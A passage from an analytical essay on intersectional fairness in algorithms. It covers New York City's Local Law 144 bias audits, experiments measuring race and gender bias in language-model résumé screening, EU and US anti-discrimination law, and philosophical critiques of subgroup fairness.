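The experience of the TSA's own officers strengthens the case against such records, because information that one administration collects under a policy of protection can serve the opposite policy under the next. Danielle Mittereder, a transgender woman, screened passengers at Dulles airport near Washington. According to her *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit against the department, two managers asked her in July 2024 why two answers on her application did not seem to match, and she told them she was transgender. Seven months later, the same managers called her in and one read her the order that barred her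 from pat-downs. The complaint says the order applies to all officers the agency knows to be transgender.

Changing the categories also makes it harder to follow a disparity over time. If the alarm rate for white passengers fell after 2024, the cause might be better software or the removal of Middle Eastern passengers from the group. Agencies can reduce this problem by asking detailed questions whose answers add up to the old categories, or by using both the old and new categories for a year. Neither method can recover a passenger's X gender marker once an airline has replaced it with an M.

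People who want to prove discrimination need fairly stable categories too. Moore could not have compared promotion rates if each employee had described her race differently. Fixed groups also prevent either side from redefining them after seeing the results. A Black woman challenging hair searches under Title VI would probably gain more from a crude count by race than from hundreds of precise self-descriptions. Auditors therefore have good reason to keep a standard list, but they can collect other information as well.

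The EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems. The EU's data protection authorities supported the aim in a joint opinion in January 2026, but wanted to keep the strict necessity test and limit the extension to cases where bias could do serious harm.

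An auditor may not need to record ordinary passengers' identities to test a body scanner. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own test set, and the TSA could similarly pay transgender, nonbinary and Black volunteers to walk through the machine carrying nothing. Twenty people would be enough to tell a 90% alarm rate from a 10% one. Volunteers might not be typical of their groups, and the test would miss searches that officers initiate themselves. Someone would also still need to know which groups to invite, though passengers had been telling the agency that for years.

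## Hiring tools: New York City's bias audit law and tests of language models

Since July 2023, employers in New York City that rely on software to choose among job candidates have had to post a table showing how often the software selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city's Local Law 144, which imposes this requirement, as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

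### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers tools that use machine learning or statistics to score, classify or rank people for a job or promotion. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer, not the software vendor, must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website before using the tool. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

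The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates each category's selection rate and impact ratio. If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scored above the median for all applicants in place of the selection rate. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. The categories come from the EEO-1, a form on which large employers report the makeup of their workforce to the EEOC. The rule's examples use two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, which makes 14 combinations.

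The median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose half the men and half the women score above it, but men hold all of the scores in the top tenth. The impact ratio is 1.0, yet an employer who interviews only that top tenth will interview no women.

The audit does not cover age, disability or pregnancy, so it would miss a tool that turned away older women or disabled Black men. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, cite research that traces these gaps partly to industry lobbying. They also point out that the law sets no pass mark. In one of the city's own examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might face a claim under Title VII.

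The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so an employer that weighs the score equally with an interview need not publish anything. This exemption depends on people exercising their own judgement, which is doubtful. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates with advice from a simulated AI. When the advice was severely biased by race, people followed it up to about 90% of the time.

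### One audit table

In this invented audit, a tool screens 1,000 applicants. The four-fifths rule would flag any ratio below 0.8.

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 246 | 49.2% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 220 | 44.0% | 0.89 |
| White | 700 | 344 | 49.1% | 1.00 |
| Black | 300 | 122 | 40.7% | 0.83 |
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
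| White women | 300 | 144 | 48.0% | 0.96 |
| Black men | 100 | 46 | 46.0% | 0.92 |
| **Black women** | **200** | **76** | **38.0%** | **0.76** |

The tool passes by sex and by race, but Black women fall below the threshold. The first four rows are not enough to show this, because a tool could produce the same totals by sex and by race while selecting 45% of Black women, 32% of Black men, 43.3% of white women and 53.5% of white men. Black men would then be the only group below four-fifths, with a ratio of 0.60.

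Suppose the tool also screened 40 people, 4% of all applicants, whose sex or race the employer did not know. The rule leaves them out of the calculation and requires only that their number be reported. Gerchick and colleagues test how much leaving such people out could affect the result by assuming they all belong to one group. If all 40 were Black women and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for Black women would be 76 out of 240 and the ratio would fall to 0.63. If it selected every one, the ratio would rise to 0.97, turning a failure into an easy pass.

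### Categories the auditor may leave out

An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the category's size and selection rate. In the city's main example, which has 2,571 applicants, every ratio by sex or race alone is at least 0.84. The only ratio below 0.8 for a combination of sex and race is 0.789, for Native American women, and an auditor could omit it because the group has only 17 people. The tool selected seven of them, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

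The figure is too uncertain to support a conclusion, which is an argument for the exclusion. But a minimum number of people would be a better way to exclude unreliable figures than a minimum share of applicants, because reliability depends on the size of the group. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people, even though its selection rate would normally be accurate to within about two percentage points. Under the current rule, auditors often omit the ratios for Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders and Native Americans, according to Gerchick and colleagues.

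The same example contains a mistake that is visible only with the combined table. It gives a selection rate of 50% for Hispanic applicants, but 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women. The rate for a whole group cannot be higher than the rates for both of its subgroups. The combined rows agree with the totals by sex, which suggests that the error is in the table by race. Using the combined figures lowers the ratio for Hispanic applicants from 0.97 to 0.84.

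### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, student researchers searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 14 and notices to candidates from 12 of the 267 employers that had open jobs under the city's jurisdiction, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The students may have missed some posted documents, and some employers may use no tool that the law covers or may have decided that theirs is not covered. Because an outsider cannot distinguish these cases from a violation, Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

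Gerchick and colleagues searched more widely, spending hundreds of hours over more than a year. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although according to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from the breakdowns by race or by race and sex combined, so checking only sex would have found none of them. Gerchick and colleagues do not separate the low ratios by race from those that appear only in the combined breakdown, so the 53% figure cannot show how often the combined breakdown was necessary.

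This result is compatible with Wright and colleagues' earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. A complete audit has 23 ratios, and if each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 60% of audits would contain at least one that did.

The audits themselves were often unreliable:

- In 83% of them, some applicants' sex or race was missing. Under the worst-case assumption described above, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share was 28%.
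- In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. Auditors had disagreed about which group to compare the others with.
- About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which reveals nothing about the tool.

Employers can also pool their data with that of other companies that use the same tool. An audit on one employer's website may therefore be based mostly on data about other companies' applicants.

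### Enforcement

The city agency relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that it had received few complaints and was taking "an education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga also said that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous mayor had given it no new resources for the law.

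The New York State Comptroller found a simpler reason for the shortage of complaints. In an audit published in December 2025, the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the agency, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. They judged enforcement "ineffective", and the agency accepted most of their recommendations.

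Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in June 2025. The agency has since become more aggressive overall. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over the agency in early 2026, and the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, enlarged its budget and staff. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

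### Changing only the name

A Local Law 144 audit compares real applicants, whose qualifications differ. A low impact ratio therefore doesn't show whether a tool reacts to race and sex or to something else on the résumé. Researchers can distinguish between the two by giving a model the same résumé several times and changing only the name.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested résumé screening with 120 first names associated with Black or white men or women. They attached the names to more than 550 real résumés and compared these with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The three models, from Mistral AI, Salesforce and Contextual AI, turned each text into a list of numbers instead of writing assessments. The résumés whose numbers were closest to the job description's ranked highest.

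The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and Black-associated names in 9%. They favoured men's names in 52% and women's in 11%. From these results, one would expect Black women to come last. But in direct comparisons, the models preferred Black women to Black men in 67% of tests and the reverse in only 15%. They never preferred Black men to white men, and the smallest gap was between white women and white men. The direction of the gender gap thus depended on race, which neither single-axis result revealed. (The percentages count how often each group won, not by how much, so they need not average out as selection rates do.)

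In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (PNAS Nexus, 2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues had five language models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, each with a randomly assigned name. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. White women and Black women tended to score higher than white men with similar qualifications, and Black men tended to score lower. At some cutoffs, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

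Averages by race would misdescribe this pattern. Suppose four groups of equal size, in which white women and Black women each score 2 points above white men, and Black men score 2 points below white men. The average for Black candidates is then 1 point lower than for white candidates, which looks like a small penalty for all Black candidates. But Black women score the same as white women, and only Black men score lower than white candidates of the same gender.

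A third experiment found the opposite preference on race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested models that included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They added details a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Any bias that emerged favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. Instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer removed it.

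In all the experiments, names can change a model's decision, and in the first two, Black men fare worst. The results conflict on whether Black candidates as a whole are at a disadvantage. The kind of model may explain part of this conflict. Wilson and Caliskan's models measure how similar two texts are, while chatbots get further training that discourages offensive answers and might overcorrect. But GPT-4o appears in both of the later studies, so the wording of the task probably matters too. Karvonen and Marks's main results are for race and gender separately, and an overall preference for Black candidates could coexist with a penalty for Black men if Black women gained enough.

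Developers have since released newer versions of all the chatbots in these experiments, so the results are weak evidence about which group a tool on sale in late 2026 would favour. They are better evidence that an auditor cannot infer this from earlier tests or single-axis results.

### What a name can stand for

Language models, much like recruiters, associate first names with race and gender, so researchers can change the names on otherwise identical résumés to test whether a hiring tool treats them differently. But researchers choose names that strongly suggest one group, and many Black Americans have names that do not. The sociologist S. Michael Gaddis found in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017) that people were less likely to recognise a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers commonly chose it. A reaction to a distinctively Black name may therefore partly be a reaction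 to class. Names also differ in how often they appear in a model's training text, and Wilson and Caliskan found that this affected which résumés ranked highest.

An experiment that holds the résumé fixed also misses discrimination that has already shaped it. If employers have steered Black women away from management, their real résumés will show less management experience, and a tool that rewards such experience will reject more of them even if it ignores names. The experiment would find no bias, while a Local Law 144 audit would record a low selection rate. A regulator would need both methods to tell a tool that reacts to identity from one that passes on earlier exclusion. Neither method covers disability or age unless researchers add other clues, such as a graduation date.

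### Combined discrimination in EU and state law

Local Law 144 requires combined figures but does not define combined discrimination. European law has come closer to defining it without requiring the figures, though Wolters writes in *Beyond Silos* that EU legislation generally treats each ground separately. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights lists 17 grounds by Wolters's count, which allows more than 131,000 combinations, though few cases would involve more than three or four grounds.

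A 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, Parris v. Trinity College Dublin, shows the consequence. A lecturer's pension scheme would pay a survivor's pension only if he had married or registered a partnership before he turned 60. Ireland did not recognise same-sex partnerships until 2011, when he was 64. The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation or by age, and held that the two grounds combined could not amount to discrimination if neither did alone. Yet a heterosexual colleague of his age could have married in time, and a younger gay colleague could have registered a partnership in time. The reasoning resembles that in DeGraffenreid. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, went further in B.S. v. Spain in 2012, faulting Spanish courts for ignoring the particular vulnerability of an African woman working as a prostitute who said the police had abused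 her.

The EU's 2023 Pay Transparency Directive defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, such as ethnic origin, disability or age. Member states had until June 2026 to put it into national law. The definition applies to pay and always includes sex, so it would not cover a disadvantage based on religion and ethnicity alone. Under the directive, the definition creates no duty for employers to collect data on grounds other than sex. A worker can now allege that her employer underpays disabled women, but she may have no figures to prove it.

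Since January 2025, California's civil rights laws have explicitly covered any combination of the characteristics they list, including in employment. State regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools and treat an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, as relevant evidence. Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice of its use, according to a briefing by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The Illinois law does not require employers to publish a table like New York's.

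### US federal policy since 2025

While these state rules took effect, the federal government was moving away from disparate impact, the legal theory that makes selection rates relevant in court. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to avoid using it as far as possible. That September, the EEOC moved to close workers' pending complaints that relied on it.

Besides attacking the Uniform Guidelines, the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion would require workers to trace a disparity to one particular policy and to show that the employer had an equally effective alternative, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The first requirement would be hard for workers to meet when a tool weighs hundreds of details from a résumé. The opinion lacks the force of law, so courts do not have to follow it, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ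 Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). By October, the EEOC had asked the White House to review its plan to withdraw the guidelines.

The administration mainly argues that fear of liability pushes employers to favour some groups by race. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, disputes this in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that disparate-impact law protects people of every race and sex and forbids only disparities that an employer cannot justify by the needs of the job. In 2021, for example, the EEOC won a settlement for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test that the company could not connect to the work. Burrows adds that the law gives employers a reason to check that an AI tool predicts performance at all.

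Combined categories make the administration's worry more plausible if anyone treats four-fifths as a quota. A fair tool that selects half of all applicants has about a one-in-six chance of selecting six or fewer from a group of 17, which would give that group a ratio of about 0.7 or lower. With 14 combined categories, an employer that adjusted its decisions whenever a ratio fell below 0.8 would often be reacting to chance. This is a reason to use statistical tests and examine whether the tool is job-related, as the law already allows, but not to ignore a large disparity that persists across thousands of applicants.

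Another federal change could affect New York's law. On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1 report, through which it has collected demographic data on workers since 1966. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the commission called the data unnecessary for its enforcement work. The city's rule defines its audit categories as the ones employers must report on that form. If the requirement ends, the city may have to write its own list of categories.

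## Does subgroup fairness misread intersectionality?

Under New York's hiring law, a tool gets the best possible result when every combination of sex and race has an impact ratio of 1.0. Many computer scientists would call such a tool intersectionally fair. Their definition, which the philosopher Youjin Kong calls "PA" for "parity" and "attributes", equates intersectional fairness with subgroup fairness. Kong thinks this definition misunderstands both intersectionality and fairness, so the tool might not be intersectionally fair.

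Kong calls parity among subgroups "a step forward" and does not want researchers to stop comparing them, but she argues against the idea that parity is enough.

### Attributes and oppression

Kong objects that the definition covers attributes, such as race and gender, but leaves out forms of oppression, such as racism and sexism. Racism and sexism harm Black women, rather than belonging to two categories in itself, and they also shape what the categories mean. Kong thinks a researcher who only divides people into smaller groups has not begun to examine this.

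One of Kong's examples is Crenshaw's later work on domestic violence. *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal* (Gasdaglis and Madva, 2020) describes two of the barriers Crenshaw found. Some shelters admitted only women who spoke English, so that residents could take part in talking therapy, and undocumented women avoided the police for fear of deportation. Kong argues that sorting women into groups such as "poor, Asian, immigrant" would not help them unless someone also studied how poverty, language and employment practices combine to keep women in abusive relationships.

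A subgroup table could reveal more here than Kong allows. If a shelter accepted 90% of English-speaking applicants and 20% of the others, an auditor who saw the gap would soon find the language rule. Kong's objection is much stronger for women who never seek help because they fear deportation. They don't appear in the shelter's records, so comparing acceptance rates would not reveal the barrier they face.

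It also identifies a gap in the usual argument for subgroup fairness. Foulds and colleagues start from the claim that overlapping systems of oppression harm people who belong to several protected categories, and infer that developers should enforce fairness for those combinations of categories. The claim is a good reason to look for disparities among these groups, but it does not show that equal rates would end the harm. Although nothing in their formula represents oppression, it is their reason for wanting equal outcomes.

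A measure can also detect harm without explaining it. Kong herself uses measures this way when she takes the error rates from Gender Shades and asks what produced them. Her objection therefore refutes the claim that intersectionality requires only equal rates, but it is not a reason to stop measuring them.

### Splitting groups without end

Kong next asks how many subgroups a developer has to protect. She imagines a company that trains a hiring algorithm on 25 years of applications. The company counts employees as successful if they stayed for four years and were promoted at least once. Few Asian women met both conditions, so the algorithm ranks Asian women low, and the company responds by requiring equal hiring rates across race and gender.

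But suppose most Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees had succeeded, while few Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees had. The algorithm would learn to prefer the visa holders. The company would have to decide whether the citizens also need protection or their record is a coincidence.

Kong argues that any general answer has a problem. If the company protects every possible subgroup, it must keep dividing them until each group is a single person, which she calls an infinite regress. If it stops earlier, its choice of groups is arbitrary, which she considers another form of fairness gerrymandering.

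Kong is right that nobody can protect every subgroup, since the combinations of attributes soon outnumber the applicants. She adds that parity between individuals would ignore race and gender, and so might do little for women of colour. This argument is weaker, because if every applicant had the same chance, Black women would have the same chance as everyone else. The stronger objection to such parity is that only a lottery gives everyone the same chance. A model that makes firm decisions selects each person either 0% or 100% of the time, so it could achieve parity only by hiring everybody or nobody.

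Stopping earlier is easier to defend. Kearns and colleagues limit their search to groups that a simple rule can describe, and give less weight to small ones. Kong asks why only "statistically meaningful" groups should deserve protection, especially when oppression may be the reason a group is rare in the data. But a statistical limit need not judge who deserves protection. An auditor with data on five people cannot report a reliable rate, however badly the model may treat them. Němeček and colleagues concede that neglecting small groups makes the technical approach inadequate for reducing intersectional bias, but they still see merit in testing every group with enough data. The limit becomes unfair when a developer treats an untested group as one that has passed. Himmelreich and colleagues propose a pessimist's test, which prevents this by withholding approval until the data is good enough.

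Another way to limit the number of subgroups is to test only the attributes that the law protects. Kong replies that legal protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is relatively new, so an auditor who followed the law in the past would have missed both. Her best evidence that choosing groups is political as well as statistical is the airport scanner. Its software had no category for nonbinary passengers, so no calculation could have shown that they were a meaningful group.

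But a political choice isn't necessarily arbitrary. The company has good reasons to protect Asian women, including its own record of rarely promoting them. It would need similar evidence of mistreatment before protecting graduates of West Coast universities. Kong's emphasis on oppression provides the kind of reason her dilemma seems to rule out, since a developer could start with the groups affected by known forms of oppression. People would disagree about which groups those are, but the developer's choice could still rest on good reasons.

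### A principle for continuing to ask

Gasdaglis and Madva write about intersectionality in general, not fairness metrics, and they think the regress is a serious problem for it. If all social categories shape one another, a claim about Black people is misleading because it leaves out gender, a claim about Black women is misleading because it leaves out class, and so on. The regress continues even at the level of the individual, because a woman's situation changes with her age, her job and whether she is the only member of her group in the room.

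They illustrate the danger with twelve Asian American women who sue over harassment. The employer could answer that no two of them suffered the same discrimination, because some are of Vietnamese descent and others Chinese, and some are middle class and others working class. A theory meant to help such women would then defeat their joint claim, much as the courts stopped Moore from representing anyone except Black women.

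Gasdaglis and Madva take their solution from Immanuel Kant, who thought that reason needs "regulative" principles. People use such principles to guide how they investigate the world, without committing to what they will find. For example, a zoologist can look for distinct species within every group of animals without assuming that each search will succeed. Gasdaglis and Madva treat intersectionality as a regulative principle. In their view, researchers and activists should proceed as if social categories affect one another indefinitely, with the aim of revealing and resisting injustice. They still need evidence to determine whether two categories affect each other in a particular case.

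They apply this to a 2014 experiment by David Pedulla, in which people recommended starting salaries for job applicants. The applicant's name suggested that he was either white or Black, and his résumé said he had led either a student council or a gay student council. Participants recommended higher salaries for the straight white man than for the straight Black man or the gay white man, but not higher than for the gay Black man. Stereotypes of Black men as threatening and of gay men as feminine seemed to offset each other. A researcher who had studied only race would have had good reason to consider sexuality next. In another study, dividing the groups further might not change the results, and the researcher could stop there.

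This defence of intersectionality is convincing, because an endless supply of questions is a problem only for someone who must answer them all before acting. It is less helpful to an auditor, who has a deadline, or to a developer training a model to be fair, who usually has to specify in advance which groups, or which kinds of group, to protect. The principle suggests treating that list as provisional and adding to it as evidence appears. It therefore supports using subgroup tests to investigate a model, but not defining fairness as equal rates across a fixed list of groups.

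When dividing groups by another attribute seems to change nothing, the attribute may not matter, or the new groups may be too small to show a difference. An auditor has good reason to stop in the first case, but in the second can conclude only that there is too little data to tell.

### Equal rates in an unequal field

Kong also objects that equal rates are not always fair. Her example is a graduate programme in philosophy. In a 2018 survey, Black people received 1.1% of US doctorates in philosophy, compared with 8.8% of doctorates in all subjects. By one estimate from 2016, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy doctorate in the United States.

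Suppose that 30 white men and 3 Black women apply, and an algorithm admits a third of each group. The programme gets ten white men and one Black woman. The rates are equal, but Kong argues that the result is unfair because it reproduces the existing imbalance. She suggests that the programme may need to admit two of the Black women, or all three. If it has 11 places, her options compare as follows:

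| Black women admitted | White men admitted | Black women's share of places | Impact ratio for white men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 (33%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 9% | 1.00 |
| 2 of 3 (67%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 18% | 0.45 |
| 3 of 3 (100%) | 8 of 30 (27%) | 27% | 0.27 |

The arithmetic supports part of her argument. When every group is admitted at the same rate, each group's share of places equals its share of applications, so any exclusion that happened before anyone applied is preserved. A subgroup test of the admissions decision would not detect that exclusion.

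Showing that unequal rates would be fair takes more argument. Kong blames the shortage on a lack of Black women professors who could act as mentors, on departments that don't take Black feminist thought seriously, and on an unwelcoming culture. Admitting more Black women might gradually change these conditions, but so might recruiting more of them to apply. If 12 applied, a programme that admitted a third of every group would take four. Higher rates for Black women would also take places from one or two white men, who did not create the imbalance. In 2023, the year after Kong's article, the US Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so a US programme that followed her suggestion would probably be acting unlawfully, though not necessarily unfairly.

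The example is also better evidence against statistical parity than against parity in general. Black women who apply despite so much discouragement may be unusually well qualified. Suppose all three are qualified, along with 15 of the 30 white men. The programme then has 11 places for 18 qualified people. It would make the false negative rates as equal as possible by admitting two Black women and nine white men. Kong's definition of PA includes equal false negative rates, so here a PA measure produces one of the results she prefers.

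Kong also questions whether fairness is about distribution at all. She follows the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who defined justice as the elimination of oppression. For example, in 2017 US lenders rejected 18.4% of Black mortgage applicants and 8.8% of white applicants. Kong would like those rates to be more equal, but points out that this would not change the history of slavery and segregation behind the difference in wealth between the two groups. Some harms are not a matter of rates. The scholar Safiya Noble found that a Google search for "black girls" returned mostly pornographic sites, though Google later fixed the results.

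The admissions example doesn't fit this argument well. A programme that admits two of the three Black women is still distributing places, and a developer could give its algorithm a different target. The search results support Young's view better, because they were insulting to Black girls and women in a way that no reallocation would repair.

### Weak and strong fairness

Kong concludes by distinguishing weak fairness from strong fairness. Weak fairness means removing bias from an algorithm after someone has found it, for instance by equalising rates across subgroups. Strong fairness means using algorithms to challenge oppression and make society fairer. A developer who wanted weak fairness in a tool like COMPAS would try to make its predictions of reoffending equally reliable for every subgroup. A developer who wanted strong fairness would first ask whether the aim was to keep people in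 prison for longer or to protect them from the poverty and violence that lead to reoffending.

The distinction between weak and strong fairness is useful because a subgroup test does not evaluate a model's purpose. A tool could have equal error rates across subgroups and still serve a policy of locking up too many people. But strong fairness does not replace weak fairness. A rehabilitation programme with a good purpose could overlook Black women if its model was trained mostly on men's records, and someone would have to compare subgroups to find out.

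In *(Un)Fairness in AI*, a shorter version of the argument on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Kong writes that algorithms should stop aiming at "an accurate reflection of discriminatory realities" and oppose those realities instead. The two aims are compatible, though, because a programme that offers housing or drug treatment has to predict correctly who will need it.

Strong fairness is also much harder to verify. One team might want to detain more defendants to protect women from violent partners, while another might want to release more to reduce the imprisonment of poor people of colour, and both could say they were challenging oppression. Kong deliberately offers questions for researchers to ask instead of a single method, and wants them to work with defendants, prisoners, judges and others whom the tool affects. She expects some computer scientists to say that this is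 not their job. She agrees that ending oppression is not their responsibility alone, but argues that they share it because their algorithms have wide effects.

### What 30 papers discussed

Kong described subgroup parity as the dominant view in computer science but did not count papers. Ovalle and colleagues did, starting with a Google Scholar search for "intersectionality machine learning". They found 75 relevant papers and kept the 30 that had appeared in AI venues. For each of Collins and Bilge's six themes, they wrote three or four questions, such as "Do the authors mention power?" A paper counted as engaging with a theme if it answered at least one of the questions, even implicitly.

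| Theme | Papers that engaged with it |
|---|---|
| Complexity | 29 (97%) |
| Social inequality | 25 (83%) |
| Social justice | 25 (83%) |
| Relationality | 18 (60%) |
| Social context | 17 (57%) |
| Power | 16 (53%) |

These figures overstate how well the papers engage with intersectionality. One of the complexity questions asks whether the paper considers combinations of social categories, which almost any paper about intersectionality does. The sample also includes Kong and other critics of subgroup fairness, who would be expected to discuss power.

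Ovalle and colleagues also applied a stricter count, which required answers to at least three questions. The share of papers counted under relationality then fell from 60% to 7%, or two papers. This is partly because relationality had only three questions, so a paper had to answer all of them. One was whether the authors discuss how their own identities shape their research. Computer scientists rarely do this, so a paper could examine the links between racism and sexism in depth and still fail.

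The judgements may also be unreliable. Three annotators read 11 of the papers, but the other 19 had "at least 1" annotator each, so most of the papers may have had only one. The three annotators were unanimous on 55 of their 66 theme judgements. If disagreement was equally common for the other 19 papers and each had one annotator, about six of those 114 judgements would differ from the majority decision of three annotators. Six changes would not close the 13-paper gap between complexity and power, but they could easily change the order of the bottom three themes.

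Ovalle and colleagues conclude that most of the papers they reviewed reduce intersectionality to subgroup fairness, and their examples support this at least as persuasively as their percentages. One paper tested "intersectional fairness" by joining the columns for ethnicity and marital status into a variable called EthnicMarital. Another described systems of power in its abstract but never used the word "power" in that sense again.

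Even so, they write that they "do not reject subgroup fairness outright". They consider such methods helpful when the methods lead researchers to ask about social structures, and object when the research stops at the metric. For example, they criticise Foulds and colleagues for using data on white women and Black men to improve estimates for Black women without stating the social assumptions involved. The criticism is fair because the method can hide a disadvantage specific to Black women. Foulds and colleagues could answer it by explaining and testing the assumption.

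### Three projects and five guidelines

In *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines*, Turcios, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked at fewer projects in more detail. After reviewing 23 papers, they chose three that explicitly cite the founding literature. These were Wang and colleagues' study of fairness methods, a series of design workshops based on feminist theory, and an analysis of language in narratives from the nineteenth-century US South. Turcios and colleagues judged each project against five guidelines, divided into 17 criteria. For instance, a project should treat identities as shaping one another, and should not simplify them to make computation easier.

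Of the 48 judgements that Turcios and colleagues could make about the projects, only one found full alignment with intersectionality. That judgement was of the workshops, which considered the wider effects of machine learning on society. Wang and colleagues' study failed all five guidelines. Turcios and colleagues ask why anyone would cite a theory centred on social justice without considering the consequences of their work for society.

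Some of Turcios and colleagues' criticisms are strong. Wang and colleagues had tried moving people recorded as "other" race into whichever racial group their data most resembled, which could merge a vulnerable group with a less vulnerable one. Turcios and colleagues are less convincing when they object to using models trained on other subgroups to make predictions about Black women, on the grounds that this contradicts the idea that identities constitute one another. The experiment tested how much the groups have in common, and its results for long commutes, where training on data about Black women worked better, are evidence for a central intersectional claim. A guideline against such tests would mean assuming that claim, whereas Gasdaglis and Madva would leave the answer to evidence.

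The two reviews also disagree about this study. Ovalle and colleagues recommend it as an example of statistics that preserve groups' distinct social and historical characteristics. Critics of subgroup fairness evidently have no agreed standard for using intersectionality faithfully. Turcios and colleagues call their framework preliminary, and three projects are too few to represent the field.

### Whether to use a different name

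Computer scientists still commonly use the word in its narrower sense. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) presents intersectionality as Crenshaw's term for discrimination against people with a combination of attributes. *MIFair* (2026) says its method for measuring and reducing bias supports "intersectionality", meaning that it can handle complex subgroups. Scholars in other disciplines continue to object. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review that compares software engineering with the human sciences, found 20 articles that criticise AI fairness for failing to deal with the complexity of social life.

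Explicit defences of the narrower use are rare. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close. It states that it uses the term for quantitative evaluation, "rather than the fuller structural sense" that Crenshaw introduced, and cites fairness gerrymandering as the justification. Fairness gerrymandering is a good reason to test subgroups, but it already has its own name, so there is no need to use Crenshaw's term for it.

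A better defence would be that words often acquire technical meanings, and that scholars of intersectionality themselves disagree about the term. Gasdaglis and Madva list interpretations of it as a theory of identity, oppression, experience and method, and note that some scholars want to reserve it for the situation of women of colour. Most of these interpretations still treat power or injustice as central, so a paper that only equalises rates leaves out something that scholars consider essential despite their other disagreements.

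One solution would be to give the two projects different names. Ovalle and colleagues lean toward this when they correct a paper for citing Gender Shades as a work on intersectionality, saying that Gender Shades is "actually a study of intersecting subgroups". *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (2023) offers a neutral term for discrimination that involves several attributes, and treats intersectional discrimination as one type. But it classifies the measures from Kearns and colleagues and from Foulds and colleagues under that type, so its terms do not separate the two projects.

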